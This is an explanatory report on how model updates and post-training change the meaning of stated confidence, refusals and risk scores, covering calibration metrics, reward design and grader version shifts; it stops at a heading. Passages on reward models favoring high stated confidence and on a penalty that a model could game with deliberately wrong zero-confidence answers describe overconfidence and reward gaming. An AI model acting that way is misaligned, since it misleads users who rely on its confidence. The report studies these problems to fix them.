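# Keeping the meaning of model confidence and refusals stable across model updates

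## What a confidence score, a refusal or a risk flag tells its user

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may report 90% confidence in an answer, decline a request, attach a warning, or label a message "high risk". People and software use these outputs as signals, meaning evidence about something they cannot easily check, such as whether an answer is right. Users learn from experience how much to trust each signal. But developers replace and retrain their models every few months, and the same words and numbers can mean something different when they come from a new model.

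Suppose an insurance office uses a model to sort 1,000 claim letters a week by type, and the model marks each answer with a confidence of either 90% or 60%. The clerks check every answer for some months and find that the 90% answers are right nine times in ten. That is good enough for a first sorting, so they begin to accept those answers unchecked and read only the other letters. The vendor then replaces the model with one that sorts 80% of the letters correctly, up from 78%. The new model marks 900 answers a week at 90% instead of 600, but only 738 of those 900 are right. The office now lets 162 wrong answers through each week instead of 60, although the data field, the confidence value in it and the office's rule are the same as before.

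### Meaning as a conditional frequency

The clerks had learned a conditional frequency, P(correct | 90% confidence), which is how often an answer is right when the model reports 90% confidence. It was 0.90 under the old model and is 0.82 under the new one. Other signals work the same way. The meaning of a refusal might be P(harmful | refused), the share of refused requests that were harmful. The meaning of a "high" risk flag might be the share of flagged items that a trained reviewer would call serious.

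A frequency of this kind depends on the stream of requests as well as on the model, so it can move while the model stays exactly as it was. Suppose that the old model's 90% answers are right 95% of the time on typed letters and 70% of the time on handwritten ones. If typed letters make up 80% of the answers at that confidence, then

P(correct | says 90%) = 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90.

A storm brings in a pile of handwritten claims, the typed share drops to 40%, and the same sum gives 0.80.

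In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had 11 models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and a minimum age, and state the probability that the guess would fall within a set margin. Official life tables supplied the true probability. With a margin of 20 years, the models stated 80.5% on average and the true figure was 92.0%. With a margin of one year, they stated 34.2% and the true figure was 9.6%. The models' confidence fell as the question got harder, but by less than the true probability did, so a customer who starts sending harder questions should expect the confidence scores to overstate accuracy by more.

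The meaning of a refusal can change even more, because harmful requests are usually rare. A model might refuse 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. If one request in 100 is harmful, then 10,000 requests produce 90 justified refusals and 99 mistaken ones, so the probability that a refused request is harmful is about 48%. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, that probability is about 8%.

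Anyone who states what a signal means has to say which traffic the statement covers. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a practitioner's handbook on fast decision models, describes written "probability contracts" that do this, for example by limiting a guarantee to English text in customer support. To find out whether the model or the traffic has changed, one can run the same items through the model again. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) makes this point about models that grade other models' answers, noting that if the grades change while the answers stay the same, the grader has changed.

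### Calibration and two ways to measure it

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that 80% of the answers it gives 80% confidence are right. The office's old model was calibrated, but the new one is overconfident at 90%. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, and it is separate from usefulness. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users choose which answers to check.

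The usual picture of calibration is the reliability diagram. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its size:

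ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared gap between each confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both. For the office they come out as follows.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
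| Answers at 90% confidence (share right) | 600 (90%) | 900 (82%) |
| Answers at 60% confidence (share right) | 400 (60%) | 100 (62%) |
| Accuracy | 78% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.074 |
| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.162 |

The new model's ECE is 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.074. A right answer at 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.01 and a wrong one has a score of 0.81, so the extra confident errors outweigh the gain in accuracy.

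ECE depends on the choice of bins, and a model can bring it to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The Brier score avoids this problem because its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability. In Roitman's worked example, where the true chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting either 90% or 50% gives 0.25. But the Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a change in the score does not show which of the two changed. Neither measure shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Subtracting accuracy from average confidence does, and for the new model this gives 87% minus 80%, or 7 points of overconfidence.

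*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that neural networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated, meaning their probabilities were less reliable. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 recent language models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and found Brier scores, where lower is better, from 0.103 to 0.367. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score from guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer releases, which did worse than the Gemini 2.5 models.

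Customers will rarely learn any of this from the launch documents. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures.

### Stated confidence and token probability

The office's model states its confidence in its reply, which this report calls stated confidence and papers often call verbalized confidence. Some interfaces also return token probabilities. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns each one a probability given everything before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product is tiny for long answers, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead.

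Token probability measures how likely the model was to produce the text, not how likely the text is to be true. It also depends heavily on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer fixed and varied only the preceding text, across five open models and four question sets. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that originally produced it. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed which kind of confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE). Reasoning written before the answer causes a similar problem. Michael and colleagues note that once a model has written "the answer should be C", the token probability of C mostly reflects that sentence.

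Models tend to round the confidence they state. On the life-expectancy questions, the conventional chat models in that study gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, and the reasoning models did so in 61.1%. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities fell on such round values. A threshold at 90% therefore falls on a value that models often state, and a slight change in how a model states confidence can move many answers across it at once.

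Two signals that have the same range and appear to measure the same thing may need separate thresholds, even within one product. *Probability Contracts* (2026) reports that Jev, a hosted decision service, gave the same event a probability of 0.84 through its yes-or-no interface and 0.97 through its multiple-choice interface. The correct value was 0.694.

### Negative flips

An update can also change the answers themselves. A negative flip is an item that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. One example in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) is a question about the loudest animal on Earth. Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, chose the blue whale, which is correct according to the answer key, and its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

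Average accuracy does not show these flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Each was right on 78.3% of the test images, yet their results differed on 10.4% of them. If the differences are split equally, replacing one classifier with the other makes 5.2% of all images newly wrong and another 5.2% newly right.

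Papers compute the negative flip rate in two ways, and the results are comparable only after conversion. Yan and colleagues divide the number of negative flips by all items, while Sheng and Lu divide it by the items the old model got right. The second method dates back at least to *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), whose compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, or one minus Sheng and Lu's rate. Multiplying Sheng and Lu's rate by the old model's accuracy gives the rate over all items. For the image classifiers the two rates are close, at 5.2% of all items and 6.6% of the items the old model got right. The difference is larger on hard tests. If the old model was right on only 30% of items, a flip rate of 6% over all items means that the new model gets wrong a fifth of the items the old model got right.

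The errors that a new model introduces harm the office mainly when the model still reports 90% confidence, because a letter marked 60% goes to a clerk, who corrects the mistake.

### What counts as an update

In the simplest kind of update, the customer chooses to adopt a new version. But many customers request a model through an alias, a general name that the developer assigns to whichever version it currently prefers. When the developer reassigns the alias, these customers get a different model without changing anything themselves. Customers can avoid this by requesting a dated version, called a snapshot, if the developer offers one.

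Customers make changes too. They may fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, perhaps to teach it the office's letter types without considering the effect on its confidence. Or they may edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each conversation. This leaves the model unchanged, but wording alone can shift its confidence scores. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rate the same fixed answers under differently worded but equivalent requests. Rewording moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8, though with 99 questions per model that is only a handful of answers each time.

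Finally, the developer may change a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests or replies and can block them on its own. This changes what a refusal means to everyone who relies on it, even though the main model answers the requests it receives as it did before.

### Shift, reordering and loss of resolution

A score can change in three ways after any of these updates. This division comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), a study of replaced grading models. For example, an old moderation model might have scored four messages 2, 4, 6 and 8 for risk, with a rule that sends anything at 6 or above to a reviewer.

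A shift moves the whole scale but keeps the items in the same order. The new model scores the messages 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the reviewer now gets three of them instead of two. Recalibration corrects this by fitting a function that converts new scores to the old scale, using items scored by both models, or to accurate probabilities, using items with known outcomes. In this example, the function only has to subtract 2. Temperature scaling, a common method for probabilities, divides the model's raw scores by a single fitted number before they are converted to probabilities, which leaves the ranking of the items unchanged.

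That property means the method cannot correct a change in the order of items. Suppose the new scores are 2, 6, 4 and 8. The average is still 5, so a dashboard that tracks the mean shows no change, but the reviewer gets a different pair of messages. More elaborate formulas do not help much either. The new model may give a 6 to two messages that the old one scored 4 and 8, and a formula that uses only the new score cannot separate them. The user has to rescore the affected items with the new model and set a new threshold, or keep the old model. The better choice depends on outcomes, since the new order may well be more accurate.

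A score loses resolution when it stops distinguishing items. In the extreme case, all four messages get a 7. Recalibration can't fix this, because any function maps all four 7s to the same number. The user should not base decisions on the new score until a different prompt or method restores the differences.

Real updates can combine these changes, as the one at the insurance office did. AUROC measures how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The old model's AUROC was 0.71 and the new one's is 0.56. Recalibration would relabel the 90% answers as 82% and the 60% answers as 62%, and the numbers would be accurate again. But the office would no longer have any group of answers that is right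 nine times in ten, and the clerks would have to accept 18 errors in every 100 unchecked letters or go back to reading them all.

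## How post-training changes stated confidence

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually in two steps. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the reward ignores stated confidence or favors high confidence, a new round of post-training can unintentionally change how often answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right.

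OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes an early measurement of how post-training changes a model's confidence. On part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, OpenAI compared the probability that GPT-4 gave to each option letter with how often that option was right. The two generally matched before post-training but matched much less well afterwards. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't show which step caused the decline, and it concerns token probabilities, not confidence that the model wrote out.

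Later work describes similar losses. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues) presents poor calibration after training on human preferences as a problem across models and training methods. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports tests of six open models in which the chat format added to the harm that instruction tuning does to calibration. The models were up to 26% more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared as the user's message. Presenting the model's answer as a user message improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining.

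### Reward models that favor high confidence

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. These answers rarely include a stated confidence, so the data gives the reward model little basis for scoring one. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models score answers that do include a stated confidence.

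They used nearly 3,000 pairs of answers from the RewardBench test set, each with a better and a worse answer. They made two copies of each answer, attached a random confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other, and recorded which copy scored higher. For the better answers, a reward model called ArmoRM scored the high-confidence copy higher 2,884 times and the low-confidence copy higher 89 times. For the worse answers, the counts were 2,598 and 374. The researchers then gave the worse answer in each pair high confidence and the better answer low confidence. The worse answer scored higher in 1,754 of 2,952 comparisons, up from 231 of 2,968 without any stated confidence.

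The bias varies a lot between models. Tulu-2-DPO-7B was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the resulting model can itself score answers. It gave the higher score to high confidence in only about 60% of the same comparisons. A developer who changes reward models between versions may therefore also change how strongly training pushes confidence up.

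It is less clear whether the bias reaches the finished model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, Leng and colleagues found that two models' stated confidence clustered near the top of the scale after RLHF, while their predecessors' was more widely spread. The calibration results were mixed. When the team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, to train a version of Llama3-8B that had only had supervised fine-tuning, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of 12 tests, often because accuracy rose. With Mistral-7B, ECE rose in 8 of 12 tests, by less than two points each time.

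The prompts in ordinary PPO training did not ask for stated confidence, so the reward model's bias had few confidence statements to affect. In another run, the researchers kept the same reward model but added a request for stated confidence to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Llama3-8B's ECE then rose above its starting value in 9 of 12 tests. In three of the tests, AUROC was exactly 0.5, so the stated confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. These results fit the proposed cause better than those of the ordinary run.

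PPO-M, one of the two corrections the team tried, retrains the reward model on answers with confidence attached, so that it scores good answers higher when they state high confidence and bad answers higher when they state low confidence. Before this retraining, the reward model for Llama3-8B gave the higher score to the high-confidence version of a bad answer in 2,785 comparisons and to the low-confidence version in 177. Afterwards, the low-confidence version scored higher in 1,855 comparisons and the high-confidence version in 1,127. The model still identified the better of two answers without stated confidence about as often as before.

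PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − Δ) × (s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score for the answer with its confidence statement removed, Δ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward for a good answer and lowers it for a poor one. The following results are for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, answering without written reasoning.

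| Training of Llama3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 |

Both corrections lowered ECE, but neither made confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. PPO-C's formula also has a weakness because it is linear in the stated confidence, s. The reward is highest at full confidence when an answer's expected score is above average, and at zero confidence when it is below average. The formula therefore gives the model no incentive to state 70% when 70% is accurate.

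The gains may not carry over to other settings either. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested both corrections on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. ECE was 0.33 for PPO-M and 0.36 for PPO-C, compared with 0.35 for a model with no confidence training.

### Rewarding only correct answers

For math, code and many factual questions, developers can do without a model of human preferences. A program checks each answer against a known solution and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q. The expected reward is

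p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence q, so the model gets the same reward whether it states 60% or 99%, and training gives it no incentive to keep q close to p, the probability that its answer is correct. "I don't know" gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being correct has a higher expected reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which is chance level. These figures fit a model that states almost complete certainty every time, because its ECE would be close to its error rate of 37%. On six other question sets, where accuracy hardly changed,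 ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

A reward for correctness affects token probabilities too, and a small example shows how this differs from supervised fine-tuning. Suppose that the right label for a certain kind of message is A in 60% of cases and B in 40%, and that the model can't tell the cases apart. If the model gives A the probability π, supervised fine-tuning minimizes

−0.6 log π − 0.4 log(1 − π),

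which is lowest at π = 0.6. The average reward for correct answers is

0.6π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.2π,

which is highest at π = 1. The model earns most by always answering A, and its token probability then no longer reflects the 60%. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, make the general form of this argument. They extend it to DPO, which widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers without tying the probability of either to how often it is right.

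### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Xie and colleagues at Amazon tested the argument by training Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data. For reinforcement learning, they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and rewards each one relative to the group's average. They measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen label. For free-form answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the token probability of "Yes". They averaged the results over seven tasks.

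| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The experiment shows a clear advantage for supervised fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning harms calibration, because Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and there was no earlier model to compare it with. Both GRPO and DPO also lowered ECE. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to higher accuracy, and the nearly unchanged AUROC after GRPO supports that explanation.

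They also applied a rule like those customers write, which looks up documents whenever confidence in a trivia answer is below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a look-up only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all the confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the rule triggered look-ups for 58% of questions with the fine-tuned model and 29% with the original, although the two models' accuracy without documents was nearly the same.

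*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, reports a similar comparison from Amazon's cloud division. On the task of labeling prompts as safe or unsafe, Qwen3-4B started with an accuracy of 74.1% and an ECE of 0.243. Supervised fine-tuning brought these to 87.5% and 0.053, and GRPO brought them to 89.0% and 0.110. Supervised fine-tuning gave lower calibration error than GRPO in all 12 combinations of model size and test set, while GRPO gave higher accuracy in 11.

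To find out why GRPO didn't fix overconfidence, the researchers sampled 64 responses to each question from the original models, which write out their reasoning before they decide. In between 95% and 99.9% of the responses, the model gave its final decision a token probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that appears in the samples, and responses with moderate confidence rarely appeared.

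The researchers then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another item that had led to a different label. The model switched to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases and again gave it a probability close to 1. The token probability reflected how clearly the written reasoning pointed to a label, and was weak evidence of whether the label was correct.

The GRPO models reasoned before deciding, whereas the fine-tuned models gave the label directly, so some of the difference in calibration may come from the written reasoning rather than the training method. All the models came from one family and had at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in large commercial models is unknown.

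The team's remedy trains the decision token separately from the reasoning. After a correct decision, it pushes the token's probability toward 1, and after a wrong one, it pushes the probabilities toward an equal split among the options. On the safety task, Qwen3-4B's ECE fell from 0.110 under ordinary GRPO to 0.071, and accuracy held at 89.6%. On CommonsenseQA, ECE fell from 0.170 to 0.129, but accuracy dropped from 81.8% to 79.2%.

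### Reasoning models and conflicting results

Training that makes token probabilities less informative can still make stated confidence better calibrated. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared chat models with reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Qwen2.5-32B is a chat model. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Skywork-32B is R1-Distill after further reinforcement learning. The ECE of their stated confidence was as follows.

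| Question set | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Skywork-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition math) | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
| FreshQA (current facts) | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 |

Much of the improvement in math came from higher accuracy, which rose from 9.7% for the chat model to 65.7% for R1-Distill. Skywork's improvement did not come from accuracy, because it solved fewer AIME problems than R1-Distill (51.3%) and still had a lower ECE, while AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93. Each model attempted only 60 AIME problems, five times each, but the results on science questions show the same pattern.

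This is consistent with the argument about correctness rewards, because a reward that ignores stated confidence lets it drift either toward accuracy or away from it. Long reasoning may help, because a model that has tried two methods and got two results has evidence of its own uncertainty. Michael and colleagues compare this to people, who become less overconfident when asked to consider why they might be wrong.

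On factual questions, reasoning helped less, and the reasoning models rarely declined to answer. Across the two factual sets, Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 times, R1-Distill 76 times and Skywork 63 times. Nearly all of the drop came with the supervised step, so the reward in Skywork's training can't have directly caused it. Zeng and colleagues calculated calibration only on the questions that a model attempted, so the reasoning models' figures include many questions that Qwen2.5-32B had declined, which may account for part of their higher error. A user who had learned that Qwen2.5-32B often declines questions it can't answer would wrongly take an answer from R1-Distill as a sign of knowledge.

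Researchers also disagree about whether to use stated confidence or token probabilities after post-training. According to Damani and colleagues, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the stated confidence of models trained with RLHF was more accurate than their token probabilities. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was slightly better for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, but the models had written out their reasoning first, which distorts the token probability of the final answer.

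In other experiments, token probabilities ranked answers better than stated confidence did. On TriviaQA, Bani-Harouni and colleagues measured similar calibration errors for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 0.346 for stated confidence and 0.316 for the probability of the answer text, but AUROC was 0.59 for stated confidence and 0.78 for token probability. In Damani and colleagues' model with the correctness reward, the two signals had almost equal ECE, while AUROC was 0.50 for stated confidence and 0.72 for token probability. In these two cases, token probability would be the better choice for a user who can fit a correction to the scores, since recalibration can't improve a ranking. Neither signal would help much if the user had to take the number at face value.

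### Rewards that make honest confidence pay

If a reward for correctness ignores stated confidence, the obvious repair is to score the confidence as well. Damani and colleagues do this in a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and that outcome, which is the Brier score. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

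p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. When the model states its true chance, its average reward is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right and 0.04 for one with a 20% chance.

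The reward for correctness is still needed alongside the Brier penalty. With the penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, whereas an honest answer with a 70% chance of being right, stated as 70%, would receive an average penalty of 0.21.

The logarithmic score gives log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its expected value is

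p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The derivative, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero at q = p, so for a given answer the model again does best by stating its true chance of being right. But adding 1 for correctness no longer ensures that the model tries to answer correctly. With natural logarithms, an honest attempt at a question the model has an even chance of getting right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. The wrong answer scores higher whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues therefore use a score with a limited range, such as Brier.

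Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would have reason to be uncertain. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed its uncertainty and then stated its confidence.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
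| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) and raised AUROC to 0.69, while accuracy fell by about one point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the model trained with the correctness reward to analyze its uncertainty reduced ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, and the RLCR model's ECE was still only 0.09 when it was told to skip the analysis. On unfamiliar question sets, however, RLCR's calibration error still averaged 21 points, which is too large to trust the stated confidence as it stands. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question.

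Rewarding Doubt, the method of Bani-Harouni and colleagues, uses the logarithmic score. The model first answers the question, then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training treats the answer as fixed and adjusts only how the model produces the confidence, so the model can't gain by deliberately giving a worse answer. The researchers also keep the confidence used in the reward slightly away from 0 and 1, where the logarithm would become infinite.

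On TriviaQA, this cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Without further training, the model's ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.448 to 0.115, but on CommonsenseQA it stayed at about 0.29. Two Qwen models and a Gemma model still had ECEs between 0.09 and 0.15 on TriviaQA. The experiments covered models of 3 to 9 billion parameters.

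Both methods need questions with checkable answers and teach the model how confident to be on the training questions. Later training that rewards only correctness would remove the incentive to keep confidence in line with accuracy.

### Hard questions and easy ones

The remaining error varies with the difficulty of the questions. Michael and colleagues, who registered their methods in advance, also gave their models ordinary test questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, but mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and it also occurs in people. One explanation is that confidence only roughly tracks accuracy.

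*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports the same tendency for 12 models on a standard set of tasks and a hard one. The gap between average confidence and accuracy was larger on the hard tasks for every model. For the GPT model, it grew from 11 to 37 points. The Claude model went from 3 points of underconfidence to 20 points of overconfidence.

Models differ in how strongly they show the effect. Michael and colleagues calculated a slope for how much each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty on their life-expectancy questions. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as the best achievable success rate, and a slope near 1 means that it hardly falls. The average slope was 0.73 for conventional chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had almost the same accuracy on these questions (53.3% and 54.4%), but their slopes were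 0.78 and 0.05. For a customer who switched from V3 to R1, high confidence on a hard question would therefore mean something very different.

Smaller differences appear between versions of one product. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 54.5% and 54.0%, with low calibration errors of 0.040 and 0.063. But average confidence fell from 53.1% to 49.8%, and the slope rose from 0.18 to 0.33.

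### Calibrated versions that disagree about the same item

Even if perfectly calibrated, two versions of a model could give the same item different confidence. For example, they might give identical answers to 1,000 insurance claim letters, while version A bases its confidence on how clear the handwriting is and version B bases it on how short the letter is.

| Letters (250 of each) | Share right | Version A states | Version B states |
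|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and short | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Clear and long | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Unclear and short | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| Unclear and long | 40% | 60% | 60% |

Each version is right on 90% of the letters it marks 90% and on 60% of those it marks 60%. Both have an accuracy of 75%, an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.165, so a reward like RLCR's would score them equally. But they state different confidence for half the letters, and each is miscalibrated on particular groups. Both are right on 80% of clear, long letters, for which version A states 90% confidence and version B states 60%.

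If the clerks accept every answer marked 90%, they let 50 errors through with either version. With version A, all 50 are in long letters with clear handwriting. After a switch to version B, all 50 are in short letters from customers whose handwriting is hard to read.

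## How scores have shifted between versions and under unchanged names

Language models generate text partly at random, so one version may give the same item different scores in different runs. A difference in scores between an old and a new version is evidence of a real change only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same version.

### Replacing a model that reviews research proposals

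Zhang and Yang, who registered their methods in advance, made the most careful measurement of how scores change when a new model version replaces an old one. They had the old and new versions of three open models (Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2) score the same machine learning research proposals with the same prompt. They ran fixed copies of the models themselves, so no provider could alter a model during the study.

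The 348 proposals came from conference submissions that human reviewers had already scored and criticized. Forty-eight of the proposals formed an anchor set, a fixed set of items that both versions score so that users can compare the versions. It contained 12 sound proposals, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary ones. The other 300 showed whether the anchor results held more widely.

On the proposals outside the anchor set, only Gemma 4 had a stricter average than its predecessor, and that difference was small enough to be chance. These results don't support the assumption, often made by people who plan such replacements, that newer models are stricter reviewers. The table gives changes in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary.

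| Replacement | Change in average score | Turnover in the top 30% | Pairs of proposals with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 86% |

The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. This is the main problem, and the average does not show it. The model failed to turn its assessments into numbers, but it still seemed to understand what it read. Its written explanations were specific to each proposal, and when the researchers asked it only to list defects, it listed slightly more for flawed proposals than for sound ones (8.75 against 8.0). The previous version had listed fewer for the flawed ones.

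That failure also depended on the prompt and the task. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning cut the share of anchors on the most common score from 90% to 65%, while changing the randomness of the output made almost no difference. When the same model reviewed code, only 31% of its scores fell on one value.

Zhang and Yang measured the noise by having every version score the proposals a second time. For Mistral 3.1, 38% of the top 30% changed between the two runs, so its users already had an unstable ranking before the replacement. The figures were 24% and 29% for the two Qwen versions, and 24% and 11% for the two Gemma versions. Replacing the version added 12 points of turnover beyond this noise for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. The exact turnover figures are somewhat uncertain, especially for Mistral, where many tied scores make membership of the top group partly arbitrary.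 With repeated scoring, the estimated turnover for the three replacements is 34% to 52%, compared with 37% to 59% in the main results.

A large reordering can still be an improvement. Gemma 4's scores correlated at 0.59 with the human reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models. A user who kept Gemma 3 to preserve the old ranking would have kept scores that agreed less with the human reviewers' scores.

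### Giving both versions the same facts

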